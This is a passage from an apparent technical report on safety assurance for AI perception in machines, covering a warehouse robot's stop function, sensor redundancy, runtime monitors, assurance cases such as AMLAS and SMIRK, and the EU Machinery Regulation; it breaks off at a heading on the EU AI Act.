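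However, if a worker walks towards the robot at one metre per second, the upper limit at h = 0 falls to −2.08, which the brakes cannot deliver. The barrier must also include the 1.2 metres that the worker covers while the robot stops, which increases the required distance from 1.05 to 2.25 metres. The limit at h = 0 is then −1.34, which is within the brakes' capability.

*Scaling-Based Reciprocal Control Barrier Functions for Nonholonomic Mobile Robots* (2026) shows how a simulation can hide this problem. The robot stayed clear of the obstacle in all five simulated cases, but the simulation set no limit on control inputs, and the filter requested inputs as large as 149. The results are therefore weak evidence that a real robot, with limited braking, would stay clear too.

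The condition also needs a correct closing speed. Mootz, Mojtahedi and Akhavian (2026), in *Radar-Native Control Barrier Functions*, measured it directly with radar and compared this with two standard ways of estimating it from successive distances. In 508 encounters, the robot's safety buffer was breached twice with the direct measurement, and 15 and 25 times with the estimates. The method's guarantee covers only motion along the line between robot and obstacle, and it assumes that sensor errors stay within known bounds and that the radar never loses the obstacle. If the distance came from the depth network instead, and the network wrongly placed a person at six metres, the limiter would use that wrong distance too.

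### When the network and the scanner miss the same person

The alternative to a scanner that carries the whole claim is a weaker scanner that shares it with the network. The robot stops if either device detects someone. The number of dangerous failures an hour is then

encounters per hour × network's miss rate × share of those misses that the scanner also misses

The test of 100,000 clean encounters put an upper bound of 3 × 10⁻⁵ per encounter on the network's miss rate. Suppose the scanner misses one person in 1,000, independently of the network. Neither device alone comes close to the target of 10⁻⁶ per hour. But with ten encounters an hour, both miss the same person at most 10 × 3 × 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻³ = 3 × 10⁻⁷ times per hour. Adding the 3 × 10⁻⁷ for the brake, cameras and processor gives 6 × 10⁻⁷, which is within the target.

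If the scanner also misses 1% of the people the network misses, the rate rises to 3 × 10⁻⁶, three times the target, even though the scanner still misses only one person in 1,000 overall. The design meets the target only if the scanner misses no more than one in 300 of the people the network misses, or one in 430 once the other parts' failures are also counted against the target.

The scanner can miss 1% of the people the network misses even if the devices have no connection, because the same situation can make both more likely to miss someone. Suppose all the scanner's misses occur when a person is low down behind a pallet, which happens in one encounter in 100, and that it misses one in ten of those people. If a tenth of the network's misses also occur in that situation, the scanner will miss one in ten of those, or 1% of all the people the network misses.

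The most direct evidence would come from people the network has missed. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) gives an example in which a model fails dangerously about 200 times in a test of 100,000 images, and a monitor catches 85 of those failures. The developers claim a detection rate of only about 30% because, at the very high confidence they chose, a sample of 200 can't rule out a true rate well below the observed one.

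For the robot, showing that the scanner overlooks at most one in 300 of the network's misses requires about 900 such misses, with the scanner catching every one. At 3 × 10⁻⁵ misses per encounter, collecting 900 takes 30 million encounters. The test that the scanner was supposed to make unnecessary is the same size, because a failure in either test is an encounter where both the network and the scanner miss.

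The team therefore needs other evidence of independence. It can stage or simulate scenes in which the network is known to fail and check the scanner on those, although staged failures may differ from the ones in service. It can also argue from physics, since glare that blinds a camera need not affect a laser or an echo. An analysis of shared causes would look for problems such as a common power supply, or a single bracket that a forklift could bend, misaligning both sensors. *Physical AI* (2026) advises testing safeguards together as well as individually, because a shared failure can compromise several of them.

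### Voting among diverse models

The same problem is worse for voting when all the models use camera images. TR 5469 suggests making models differ by using separate teams, labelling rules, training data, hardware and sensors, but developers have no single measure of whether the models are diverse enough.

Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, counted shared errors directly by running several object detectors on 2,000 images from a driving simulator. For each combination of detectors, they calculated how often at least one was right and how often all were. For a pair, these two figures give the rate of shared errors and the highest rate expected if the detectors erred independently.

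| Pair of detectors | Errors that both made | Most to expect from independent errors | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n and YOLOv11n, from one family | 14.5% | 3.6% | 4.1 |
| YOLOv8n and RT-DETR | 9.6% | 3.4% | 2.8 |
| FCOS and SSD | 7.1% | 3.9% | 1.8 |

Even in the best of these pairs, the detectors shared more than a third of an average detector's errors, whereas sharing 1% was enough to make the robot's case fail. In another test, all five detectors were wrong on the same 4.4% of objects. These detectors make far more mistakes than any safety function could be allowed to, and their errors include false detections as well as misses. The overlap among very rare misses could be smaller, but someone would have to measure it.

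The miss rate also depends on the voting rule. If three detectors each miss 1% of people independently, a robot that stops when any one of them reports a person misses one person in a million. It misses about three in 10,000 if two detectors must agree, and about 3% if all three must. A protective stop should therefore normally act on a single report, even though this causes more needless stops. Requiring agreement is better suited to decisions that permit motion, such as whether the robot may start moving again.

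### What monitors caught in 2025 and 2026

Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, built a monitor called FAME (Formal Assurance and Monitoring Environment) for a pedestrian detector in a simulated car. They first wrote a rule in ordinary language, which said that while a pedestrian is within 30 metres in front of the car, the detector must report that pedestrian with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. They then translated the rule into a formal language for signals that change over time and automatically generated the monitor's code from it. The monitor used less than 0.1% of the processor time the detector needed.

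The tests covered 100 ordinary scenarios and 100 difficult ones with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians. The detector broke the rule in 31 of the difficult runs without giving any warning. The monitor caught 29 of these, or 93.5%, and raised no false alarms in the ordinary runs.

The monitor caught 29 of 31 breaches, but the samples are small. The true detection rate could be as low as 79%, and Yang and Wang calculate that the false alarm rate could be as high as 3.6% per run. At ten encounters an hour, that would mean a needless stop about every three hours. They also counted failures by the same rule that the monitor enforces, so 93.5% is the share of rule breaches it caught, which may differ from the share of dangerous situations it would catch.

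*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) reports much weaker results from monitoring a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. Three monitors ran in series. The first checked the aircraft's position and attitude against the permitted approach, the second compared simple image properties such as brightness with the training data, and the third looked for unusual values inside the network. The network was wrong on 20.2% of 2,212 images. Together the monitors caught about half of these errors, but they also rejected images that the network had got right, amounting to 31.1% of all images.

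The monitors accepted 59.2% of the images, and the network was wrong on 17.7% of those, only slightly better than its 20.2% error rate on all the images. The monitors caught 48% of the errors, while rejecting the same number of images at random would have caught 41%. Dario and colleagues consider the loss of availability too great for safety-critical use.

Their test with artificially degraded images shows why a high catch rate can be misleading. Under the strongest noise, the monitor that checks image properties caught every error, but only because it rejected every image. Under a moderate frosted-glass blur, it caught only about a sixth of the errors.

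A monitor trained for one particular danger did better. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) trained a monitor to predict when a detector would miss a person. The monitor compares the detector's internal values with those of a second, general-purpose vision model. At a 5% false alarm rate, the detector found 84.5% of the people in the images the monitor accepted, compared with 64.3% of the people in all images. The detector still missed nearly one in six people in the accepted images.

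Other designs try to correct the AI's output instead of rejecting it. In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026), a simulated car drove safely in all 54 scenarios when it received perfect measurements, but in only nine with its learned perception. With a correction module added, it drove safely in 33 of the other 45. It failed in the remaining 12 because the perception errors were larger than those in the data the researchers had used to derive the correction.

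None of these monitors would reduce the robot's dangerous failure rate enough to meet its target. Without a scanner, the network's bound allows 3 × 10⁻⁴ dangerous failures an hour. A monitor that caught 93.5% of the misses would reduce this to 2 × 10⁻⁵, which is still 20 times the target. To meet the target, a monitor would have to catch 99.7% of the misses.

### Monitors that need the same perception

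In both of the failures that FAME missed, the detector had confidently classified a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. Yang and Wang propose a new rule that a real pedestrian must never be labelled a statue. The monitor can check this rule in a simulator, where data on which objects are real pedestrians is available, but on the road it would need a second perception system to identify them.

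The monitor also works best on people the detector has already detected. In one run, glare hid a pedestrian for 12 frames, and the monitor flagged the problem because it had been tracking that person and the track disappeared. If the same person had stepped out during the glare, there would have been no lost track for the monitor to flag.

The warehouse robot can avoid this difficulty because its scanner can measure the distance to an obstacle without recognizing a person. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) gives the similar example of comparing distances from a laser with those from a stereo camera, which reduces how much the AI has to be trusted. But a distance sensor cannot read a stop sign, and Dario and colleagues note that complex vision tasks have no straightforward alternative to deep networks. An independent check then has to use other information, such as a map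 of where the signs are.

Better recognition cannot solve the problem of hidden space, because neither the network nor the scanner can see a worker behind a shelf. *A Closed-Form Dual-Barrier CBF Safety Filter for Holonomic Robots* (2026) uses one barrier to keep the robot a safe distance from known obstacles and another to keep it a stopping distance from space it has not yet mapped. *OcclusionCBF* (2026) goes further by ensuring that the robot always has a back-up manoeuvre against obstacles that might emerge from hidden space. Its proof covers every movement included in the prediction of where these obstacles could be, but it does not cover a worker who runs faster than predicted.

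### Machines that cannot simply stop

All these designs end in a safe response. The warehouse robot has an unusually good one because it can stop within about a second. An aircraft on final approach cannot stop, so after each rejected runway image it has to use another source of position or, eventually, abort the landing.

Cutting the power, the classic emergency measure, creates a new hazard in robots with legs. EHS Today's *Why AI Should Never Be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* points out that a wheeled robot without power stays where it is, while a two-legged one, weighing up to 150 pounds, falls over. The back-up therefore has to keep the robot balanced, so the motors, the battery and the balance controller become part of the safety function.

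A robot that is holding something may also need more than one response. *Physical AI* gives the example of a robot carrying a mug, which it could set down only if a suitable surface were within reach. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, recommends interrupting tests at random moments by withdrawing the robot's permission to act, and comparing what it does with an exit plan that engineers have approved. This would reveal the points in a task where no safe exit exists.

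False alarms are also dangerous when stopping can injure someone. Suppose one in 100,000 needless emergency responses injures somebody. At FAME's upper limit of 3.6% false alarms per encounter and ten encounters an hour, the monitor alone would cause 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ injuries an hour, which is more than the robot's entire allowance for dangerous failures. Making the monitor more sensitive would then increase the risk.

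### Limits that leave the AI nothing to do

TR 5469 warns that simple limits can make an AI component behave like the limiter, which removes the reason for having it. For example, suppose the robot can see only one metre past the end of a shelf, and a worker could walk out towards it at one metre per second. The barrier that allows for the worker's walking then permits at most 0.72 metres per second, less than half the normal speed. The robot will pass every shelf end at the speed the limiter sets, however capable the AI is.

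Sometimes this is the right result, because a faster robot with the same view could not be made safe. In other cases, the limit comes from a crude sensor rather than the hazard. The chip maker NVIDIA describes autonomous forklifts that load trailers. Their onboard safety sensors wrongly detect the cargo and trailer walls as obstacles, so the forklifts slow to a crawl or stop when nobody is in danger. Fraunhofer IKS's *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments* describes the same problem with conventional safety measures in general, and presents AI perception as a promising remedy that still has technical problems.

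### Whether AI should ever carry the safety function

EHS Today argues that AI may plan routes and learn from repeated trips, but that an independent layer with defined, verifiable logic must decide whether the robot stops. Its reason is that nobody fully understands how an AI-based safety system will behave in every situation, so such a system has no true fail-safe. The published results on monitors give this argument considerable support. A conventional sensor can reach the target for the robot's protective stop, whereas the network cannot be shown to reach it.

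The argument is weaker where conventional sensors do not cover the hazard. EHS Today itself describes a robot in New Jersey that punctured a can of bear repellent in 2018, after which 24 workers went to hospital. The robot did what its designers intended, but its safety system did not account for what the robot was carrying. Verifiable logic does not help against a hazard that nobody has specified or that the sensor cannot detect, and banning AI would leave some of those hazards uncovered.

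NVIDIA disagrees, writing that "AI-driven safety is the key" now that robots are moving out of safety cages. It sells a platform for this purpose, so it has a commercial interest in the claim. Invanta's *Safer industry thanks to AI* (2025) also supports using AI for safety. It announced an AI camera sensor, certified to SIL 1, that stops a machine when it detects a person in a critical zone. SIL 1 is one level below what the robot's stop needs.

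In practice, the two sides are closer than their stated positions suggest. In NVIDIA's design for the forklifts, cameras on the walls and an AI model look for people in the loading area, but a simple program on a separate part of the chip makes the decisions. If a camera is blocked or the light changes too much, a monitor raises an alarm and the forklift's conventional safety system takes over again.

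The muting remains in dispute. While the area appears empty, the program switches off the forklift's own protection so that the forklift can work at full speed. During that time, no independent scanner can catch what the AI misses. If one worker an hour walked in and the AI missed 3 × 10⁻⁵ of them, there would be 3 × 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures an hour, 30 times the robot's target. An AI that can switch off another safeguard needs as much proof as if it carried the safety function alone, whereas one that can only add stops needs little, provided that needless stops are harmless.

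## Combining partial evidence in an assurance case

The warehouse robot's team has several kinds of evidence, but none is enough on its own. Its data checks can't show what the network learned, its test was too short by a factor of 300, and its calculation for two sensors depends on how often both miss the same person. An assurance case, which engineers often call a safety case, combines such evidence into a written argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment.

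### Claims, assumptions and defeaters

The team building an assurance case starts with a claim, such as that a product is safe, and divides it into narrower claims. In an article for KAN, Adler and Kläs of the German research institute Fraunhofer IESE give the example of an electrical product. The product is safe only if the electrical hazard is under control, which requires an undamaged power cable, which in turn requires adequate insulation. Where the team stops dividing a claim, it has to supply evidence, such as a test report on the insulation. Some steps hold only under an assumption, such as that the current stays below a certain level, and the team records this in the case.

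A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim or the step that leads to it. For example, the laboratory may have tested a different cable. The team then has to disprove the defeater, change the product, or openly accept the doubt as part of the remaining risk.

When established techniques cover only part of the work, the team has to build the rest of the argument itself. Adler and Kläs recommend assurance cases for new technologies that people have too little real-world experience with. In an assurance case, a team can combine a proof of one property, a test and a separate safety mechanism in whatever way suits the machine, but an assessor then has to judge new reasoning each time.

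### The stages of AMLAS

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, by Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), provides ready-made argument structures and a process for collecting the evidence.

| Stage | What the team does | What it must be able to claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Assigns system safety requirements to the learned component | The component's part in each hazard is clear |
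| 2. Requirements | Turns them into measurable performance and robustness requirements | The new requirements keep the original intent |
| 3. Data | Sets data requirements and builds separate sets for development, internal testing and verification | The data are sufficient |
| 4. Learning | Trains and tests the model, and logs the design decisions | The development was appropriate |
| 5. Verification | Tests the model on unseen data, or proves properties of it | The model meets its requirements |
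| 6. Deployment | Integrates the model, runs realistic scenarios and monitors assumptions | The system stays safe in use |

The second stage takes the most judgement. A developer cannot measure whether a network that draws boxes can "identify pedestrians in their correct position", so the AMLAS example turns this requirement into a rule that no box may be more than 10% larger than the smallest box that contains the whole pedestrian.

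AMLAS treats the requirements from stage 1 as correct and leaves their proof to the safety case for the whole system. It also requires the acceptable risk as an input. As Adler and Kläs point out, it does not define what "sufficiently safe" means for an AI system, so a team could complete all six stages with a threshold that is far too lenient.

### What changes for reinforcement learning

Hawkins and colleagues wrote AMLAS mainly for models that learn from a fixed data set. Imrie and colleagues adapted it for reinforcement learning in AMLAS-RL, which replaces the data sets with plans. They made further changes because a reinforcement learning model acts on its surroundings. The model's requirements largely coincide with those of the whole system, and the team has to judge sequences of actions because a single action is seldom safe or unsafe by itself. The developers also log the reward function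 so that others can look for signs of reward hacking.

Their example is a simulated delivery vehicle. It must reach its goal before its energy runs out in at least 60% of missions, hit an obstacle in at most 10%, and spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones. In 1,000 internal tests, it succeeded 60.2% of the time, collided in 7.56% of missions and spent an average of 15.9 steps in unsafe zones. An independent team got similar results from 500 random missions. The team then ran 250 missions that started close to the obstacle. The success rate fell to 57.6% and the time in unsafe zones rose to 23.5 steps. Because the vehicle failed these two requirements, Imrie and colleagues advise going back to stage 3.

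The targeted test is the most convincing part of the example because it revealed a weakness hidden by the average over random missions. The earlier passes are weaker evidence than they appear. A success rate of 60.2% in 1,000 missions is compatible with a true rate of about 57%, and an average of 15.9 steps doesn't show that every mission took fewer than 20.

The independent team also checked a simplified mathematical model of the vehicle. The two properties printed for this check swap the codes for reaching the goal and hitting the obstacle, so the first would require a collision in at least 60% of missions. The reported results suggest that the error is only in the text, but an assessor who looked at the percentages alone would not notice it.

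### Two lines of argument from ExamAI

The research project ExamAI addressed the question that AMLAS leaves open. Adler and Kläs describe its proposal as two independent lines of argument. The first is meant to show that the team has reduced the risk as far as practicable by choosing the most effective combination of measures and implementing it as well as possible, weighing costs against benefits. The second is meant to show with numbers that the resulting risk is low enough.

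For the robot, the argument from practicability would cover measures such as driving more slowly past the ends of shelves. At half speed, the stopping distance falls from 1.05 metres to 0.34. If this adds a few seconds to each trip, the team should do it even if calculations show that the stop already meets its target. The numerical argument would compare the stop's failure rate with the limit of 10⁻⁶ an hour.

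A team needs both to adopt every practicable measure and to meet the numerical target. A robot could still injure people too often after every practicable measure has been adopted, and then it should not run. The team's calculation could also meet the target only because of a mistaken assumption, and a cheap precaution that seemed unnecessary under that calculation might then protect somebody. A later project, LOPAAS, is combining these lines of argument with other approaches.

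### A short case for the warehouse robot

Suppose the robot stops if either the depth network or a simple scanner detects someone. The main claim is that, in this warehouse, the protective stop fails dangerously less than 10⁻⁶ times an hour. This claim depends on five narrower ones.

| Claim | Evidence | Status | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hazard analysis covers how people meet the robot, at most ten times an hour | HAZOP, site survey, counts of encounters | Count supported, completeness assumed | A new kind of encounter, or a busier route |
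| The data cover every listed scenario | Image counts by scenario, site and worker, and label checks | Supported | Wrong distances behind glass doors |
| The network misses at most 3 people in 100,000 | 100,000 encounters without a miss | Supported with 95% confidence, if encounters are independent | The same few workers in most encounters, new lamps, or retraining |
| The scanner overlooks at most one in 430 of the people the network misses | Different physics, staged failures, analysis of shared causes | Assumed | A situation that is hard for both, such as people crouching behind pallets |
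| The other parts fail at most 3 × 10⁻⁷ times an hour, and the robot stops within 1.05 metres | Failure data and brake tests | Supported | A wet or polished floor, or worn brakes |

The failure rates add up to almost exactly 10⁻⁶ an hour because the team calculated the scanner's figure of one in 430 from that total instead of measuring it. They then looked for reasons to believe the scanner achieves it. An assessor should spend most of the available time on the scanner's row.

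The claim about the data gives the team a reason to think the clean test was more than luck. But it is not part of the sum, so no number of well-labelled images would lower the bound on the miss rate.

If the whole claim relied on a certified sensor instead, one row about the sensor would replace the three rows about the data, the network and the shared misses.

### SMIRK, a complete published case

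Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published an AMLAS case with all 34 prescribed documents in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*. SMIRK is a pedestrian emergency braking system that exists only in a driving simulator. The team made its operational domain as easy as they could: a rural road in clear daylight, with a top speed of 70 kilometres an hour, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

SMIRK's radar reports any object that the car would reach in less than four seconds. A neural network then checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, a second network compares the area around the person with the training images and rejects the detection if the two differ too much. If the detection also passes a few plausibility rules, such as that a pedestrian can't be in midair, the car brakes at full power.

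The second network is there because needless braking is a hazard too. A driver can still brake if SMIRK misses someone, but cannot counteract a sudden stop for a traffic cone. The safe response to an unfamiliar image is therefore to leave the braking to the driver, which is the opposite of the warehouse robot's response.

The simulator offers eight human figures. The developers trained the detector on three and tested it on two others. Engineers who had not helped build it then used the remaining three for the final verification, on 208,884 images.

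| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With the unfamiliar-image check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate within 80 metres | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Miss rate within 50 metres | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 metres | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Sequences of five images with two or more misses, within 80 metres | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detector alone made too many false detections. The check solved that problem but raised the number of images with a missed person within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927. More than nine tenths of the additional misses were of one figure, a male construction worker, whose misses rose from 54 to 2,600. SMIRK also ignores anything it has once rejected, so a single wrong rejection removes its protection for the rest of the encounter. The log of erroneous behaviour that AMLAS requires covers partly hidden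 people and distant children but not the worker.

Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK met all its requirements, but the last row of the table contradicts this. The written requirement allows two or more misses in at most 1% of sequences. The complete component had them in 2.3%, which fails the requirement but falls within the 3% limit used in the results section.

The limits have little to do with risk. The 93% figure comes from an example in the AMLAS guidance, and Borg and colleagues justify it by showing that SMIRK can reach it, rather than by deriving it from a tolerable number of injuries.

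They then tested the whole system in 25 scenarios with a pedestrian and 13 with a simple shape such as a cone, and repeated each with small random changes. SMIRK did not brake in any of the 26 runs with a shape. Even if those runs had been a random sample, they would only put an upper bound of about 11% on the rate of needless braking.

Two of the 25 original pedestrian scenarios ended in a collision. In one, SMIRK slowed the car from 11 metres per second to 3.1 before the impact. In the other, somebody 20 metres away ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second, and the car hit the person at 15.99. The collision was about a second away, so prompt braking at full power should have slowed the car by several metres per second. Borg and colleagues report that SMIRK braked without delay, but they measure delay from the moment the radar raises the alarm, so their figures exclude any lateness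 in the alarm itself. SMIRK still meets its top requirement, which is only to brake when a collision is imminent.

Borg and colleagues report other gaps. They say that nobody should ever use SMIRK in a real vehicle. The simulator contains only what they put in it, so the detector has encountered very few objects other than pedestrians. All pedestrians share one radar signature and all shapes share another, which may have made the system tests too easy. The check for unfamiliar images works so poorly at close range that they switched it off below ten metres. With the check running, SMIRK missed the person in 22% of the images where the edge of the frame cut somebody off. Their industrial partners were so worried about liability that the published case largely conceals who did which part of the work.

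The case does not establish that SMIRK is safe, even on its simulated road. It is still valuable because an outsider can compare the published pages and find both the problem with the construction worker and the change from 1% to 3%.

### Assurance 2.0 for a self-driving car

Assurance 2.0, a framework by Bloomfield and Rushby, makes defeaters part of the case from the start. Developers search for reasons why the system might be unsafe and add side claims to justify individual steps of the argument. They aim to reach a point where no credible new information would overturn the conclusion.

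Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, apply it to AV2.0, a system in which one neural network performs all the driving tasks. AV2.0 comes from Wayve, which employs one of the paper's authors. The researchers divide the car's life into requirements, testing and operation, and split these into 15 activities. For each activity, they examine the people, tools, methods, materials and organization involved, and add a claim about how the team measured each of these. This produces at least 150 parts, which they record in spreadsheets.

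Three portions of the case have been published. For example, the evidence that the right people planned the tests is their résumés and a report confirming their qualifications. The evidence for the monitoring methods is a set of documents that passed an audit. None of the published tables contains a defeater or a result from driving.

The scheme should help a large company notice when nobody is responsible for a task such as setting up the test environment. The breakdown, which Chen and colleagues describe as exhaustive, is exhaustive only about activities, so a team could fill in all 150 parts without considering a case such as a worker behind a glass door. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are qualitative and insufficient for complex evidence.

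### Mattiuzzo's objection

In 2021, Mattiuzzo of KAN raised the more basic problem that an assurance case of this kind defines safety mainly through process criteria an assessor can verify, rather than through properties of the product. Mattiuzzo argued that someone would have to show that these criteria are complete and reliable before such a case could come close to the level of safety in European product law. Strictly speaking, regulators could not write a framework for such cases until then.

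Mattiuzzo notes that nuclear engineers and aircraft makers have long relied on assurance cases, and that others use them for safety software. IEC 61508 offers another precedent by accepting careful development in place of a measured failure rate. But its criteria for careful development gained acceptance through decades of experience with conventional systems, and the criteria for trained models have no comparable record. SMIRK's developers produced every document that AMLAS requires, but this did not prevent the mismatch between requirement and test.

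A better reply is that a case need not consist of process criteria. The brake tests, the sensor's failure data and the 100,000 encounters all concern the robot itself. An assessor can use Mattiuzzo's objection as a test by crossing out every claim about how people worked and seeing what remains. If the robot's main claim rests on a certified sensor, nearly all of its case remains. SMIRK's simulator results would also remain, but almost nothing would be left of the published portions of the AV2.0 case.

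Requiring proof before any framework exists seems too strict, because much of the evidence about the criteria can come only from machines in use. Operators can collect this evidence without relying on the criteria, as long as the AI can only trigger extra stops and needless stops are harmless.

### Confirmation bias and false precision

The people who write a case usually want it to succeed. Chen and colleagues list confirmation bias among the unsolved problems of Assurance 2.0. In the SMIRK project, three of the authors decided in a meeting that the tests of the two main requirements had passed.

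The usual remedies are to search for defeaters and to carry out the independent verification that AMLAS requires. These help only if the people doing them are actually independent, because a team that writes its own defeaters will tend to choose ones it can answer. It would be better to have someone with no stake in the approval write the defeaters, and to publish any that remain unanswered.

Confidence scores create a different problem, because the combined score depends on how many claims the team divides the argument into. Suppose an assessor is 95% confident in each of the robot's five claims. If the doubts are unrelated, the confidence that all five hold is 0.95⁵, or 77%. If the team splits each claim in two and the assessor gives each half 95% as well, the result falls to 60%, although nothing about the robot has changed.

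A high score can also hide a large risk. Suppose the assessor is 95% sure that the scanner overlooks at most one in 430 of the people the network misses, but sees a 5% chance that it overlooks one in ten. With the network at its upper bound, that small chance alone contributes

0.05 × 10 × 3 × 10⁻⁵ × 0.1 = 1.5 × 10⁻⁶

expected failures an hour, which is already above the target. Used like this, a rough number is helpful, because it shows which doubt matters most. Chen and colleagues want more quantitative models of confidence. Until such models have a track record, a plain label of "supported", "assumed" or "open" is more honest than a percentage for any claim that has no data behind it.

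### Keeping the case valid

An assurance case describes the machine and its surroundings at one moment. AMLAS therefore requires the team to monitor the key assumptions throughout operation and to have a response ready if one of them fails. In its example, a self-driving car measures the light and returns control to the driver when it gets too dark for the pedestrian detector. Adler and Kläs propose building parts of the case into the machine's software so that the machine checks the assumptions itself.

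Most of the table's last column can be measured for the robot. The robot can count its encounters, record how quickly it slows down at every stop, and log each time the scanner detects a person and the network does not. A fleet of 100 robots running nonstop meets people about 720,000 times a month, so the network should miss a person in at most about 22 of those encounters if its miss rate is within the claimed limit. If the log contains 40 such cases, the claim is almost certainly false.

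Neither device logs the people whom both fail to detect, and those are the ones who get hurt. The team can learn about them only from contact bumpers, workers' reports and injuries. Near-miss reports are therefore part of the evidence, and an operator who punishes workers for making them weakens the case. After an incident, Chen and colleagues recommend that the team analyse the causes, correct them, assess how the correction affects the rest of the system and update the case.

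Retraining has wider effects. AMLAS requires the team to repeat the deployment stage for every update. After the robot's network is retrained, the team can no longer rely on its claims about the miss rate and the scanner, because the new network may miss different people. The team must also check any new data, but it can keep its claims about the hazards and the brakes. Writing the case down lets the team see at a glance which claims still hold.

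*Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* (2021) describes a planned later version of SMIRK that would retrain its networks every night. A fleet of 100 robots needs about four days to repeat a test of 100,000 encounters, so nightly retraining would replace each version before the team had finished testing it. AMLAS suggests running a new version in the real environment while a stable system stays in control. The team can then compare the two on the same images and release the new version only after enough comparisons.

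### When an assessor should refuse

Some faults justify rejecting an assurance case without any calculation. The main claim may lack a named hazard, a limit or an operational domain, so no evidence could contradict it. The evidence may come from an earlier version of the model, or from images the developers had already used to choose the model. The limits may also differ between the requirements and the test report, as they did for SMIRK. This may be an innocent mistake, but the assessor can't know which limit the team considers safe.

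An assessor should also refuse to accept the case if a threshold has no connection to tolerable risk. A miss rate of 7% might be acceptable for a system that backs up an attentive driver, but somebody has to make that argument. An unexplained accident or test failure is another reason to refuse, and one unexplained collision in 25 scenarios should outweigh a hundred thousand correctly labelled images.

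The hardest decision is which assumptions to accept. Every assurance case has some, and refusing them all would rule out conventional machines too. An assumption is tolerable if the team can monitor it and the machine can still reach a safe state when the assumption fails, as with the number of encounters. An assumption is grounds for refusal if the main claim depends on it, nobody can test it beforehand, and the first sign of its failure would be an injury.

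The claim about the robot's scanner is an assumption of this kind, so an assessor should reject the two-sensor case as it stands. The team could resubmit it with a better scanner, or ask for permission to run the robot only in aisles closed to people.

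## What regulators and assessors accept in different sectors

An assessor who rejects the warehouse robot's two-sensor case can keep the robot off the market only where the law requires that assessor's approval. For machines sold in Europe, this requirement can depend on whether a frozen neural network has "self-evolving behaviour", which the law does not define. Aviation and nuclear regulators examine safety-critical designs themselves, while US car makers certify their own vehicles. Sectors also differ on whether a trained model may keep learning in service and on what evidence can replace the usual methods.

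### Machinery

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027. It allows a trained model to perform a safety function. However, the manufacturer must involve a notified body in approving safety components with "self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" and machines that have such systems built in. A notified body is an independent organization that a member state has authorized to assess products. It can examine a sample design, approve the manufacturer's whole quality system or check every unit. If the AI is built into a robot, this assessment covers only the AI system.

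The rules are less strict for a conventional laser scanner that detects people. Its manufacturer may carry out the assessment itself if it has applied harmonised standards that cover every relevant requirement. These are European standards that give a product a legal presumption of conformity. For machines on neither list, which include most mobile robots, the manufacturer's own assessment is enough.

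The criteria for the stricter list resemble the definition of Class III in TR 5469. A category belongs on the stricter list if it has a serious inherent risk and, for example, lacks harmonised standards or a reliable method of risk assessment. The European Commission can move a category to the less strict list when knowledge advances, even if the machines are no less dangerous.

The Machinery Regulation defines 38 terms, but not "self-evolving behaviour". The robot's depth network has frozen parameters, so it does not evolve in the ordinary sense. Intertek (2025), a testing company, reads the phrase more broadly. It accepts that most models are static once deployed, but concludes that a system trained beforehand still counts if its designers made it able to adapt its behaviour based on that learning. Intertek sells assessments, so it would benefit from the broad reading.

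The wording supports the narrow reading, because manufacturers must consider hazards from the "intended evolution" of a machine's behaviour that are foreseeable when they put it on the market, which suggests that the evolution happens afterwards. But a frozen network lacks accepted methods of assessment just as a learning one does, so the purpose of the list supports the broad reading.

If the narrow reading is right, a manufacturer that builds the depth network into its robot can approve the robot on its own. If it sold the network and camera as a separate sensor, the sensor would be a protective device that detects people. The manufacturer could avoid using a notified body only by applying harmonised standards that cover all relevant requirements, and EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) reports that none yet address AI. Independent scrutiny would therefore depend on how the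 manufacturer sold the network, although the danger to workers would be the same.

The Regulation allows more learning in service than the table in TR 5469, which rules it out wherever the AI can affect the safety function. The Regulation forbids only changes to settings or rules that could lead to a hazardous situation, including changes made during a learning phase. The controller that estimates its own braking distance would fail this test, because it could brake too late on a wet floor. A version that kept the stopping distance fixed and learned only how smoothly to brake could pass.

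The EU Machinery Regulation sets no maximum failure rate. It requires that errors in the control system's logic not lead to hazardous situations, which no perception network can guarantee. A general clause allows manufacturers to fall short of an objective that the state of the art cannot meet, but they must come as close as possible. Measurable limits must come from standards, and older guidance does not provide them for AI. For example, ISO/TR 22100-5, a 2021 technical report on machine learning in machinery, excludes AI in safety systems such as safety sensors.

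Accident records are another weak point. *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026) describes a hypothetical forklift whose AI brake fails to recognize a colleague stepping out from behind boxes. The driver and the safety representative have no record that could show whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. The Machinery Regulation requires self-evolving machines to record data on their software's safety decisions and keep the data for a year. But the data are only for demonstrating conformity to a national authority that makes a reasoned request, so this rule gives the driver no right to see them. On the narrow reading, the rule does not apply to a frozen network.

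### AI safety components under the EU AI Act

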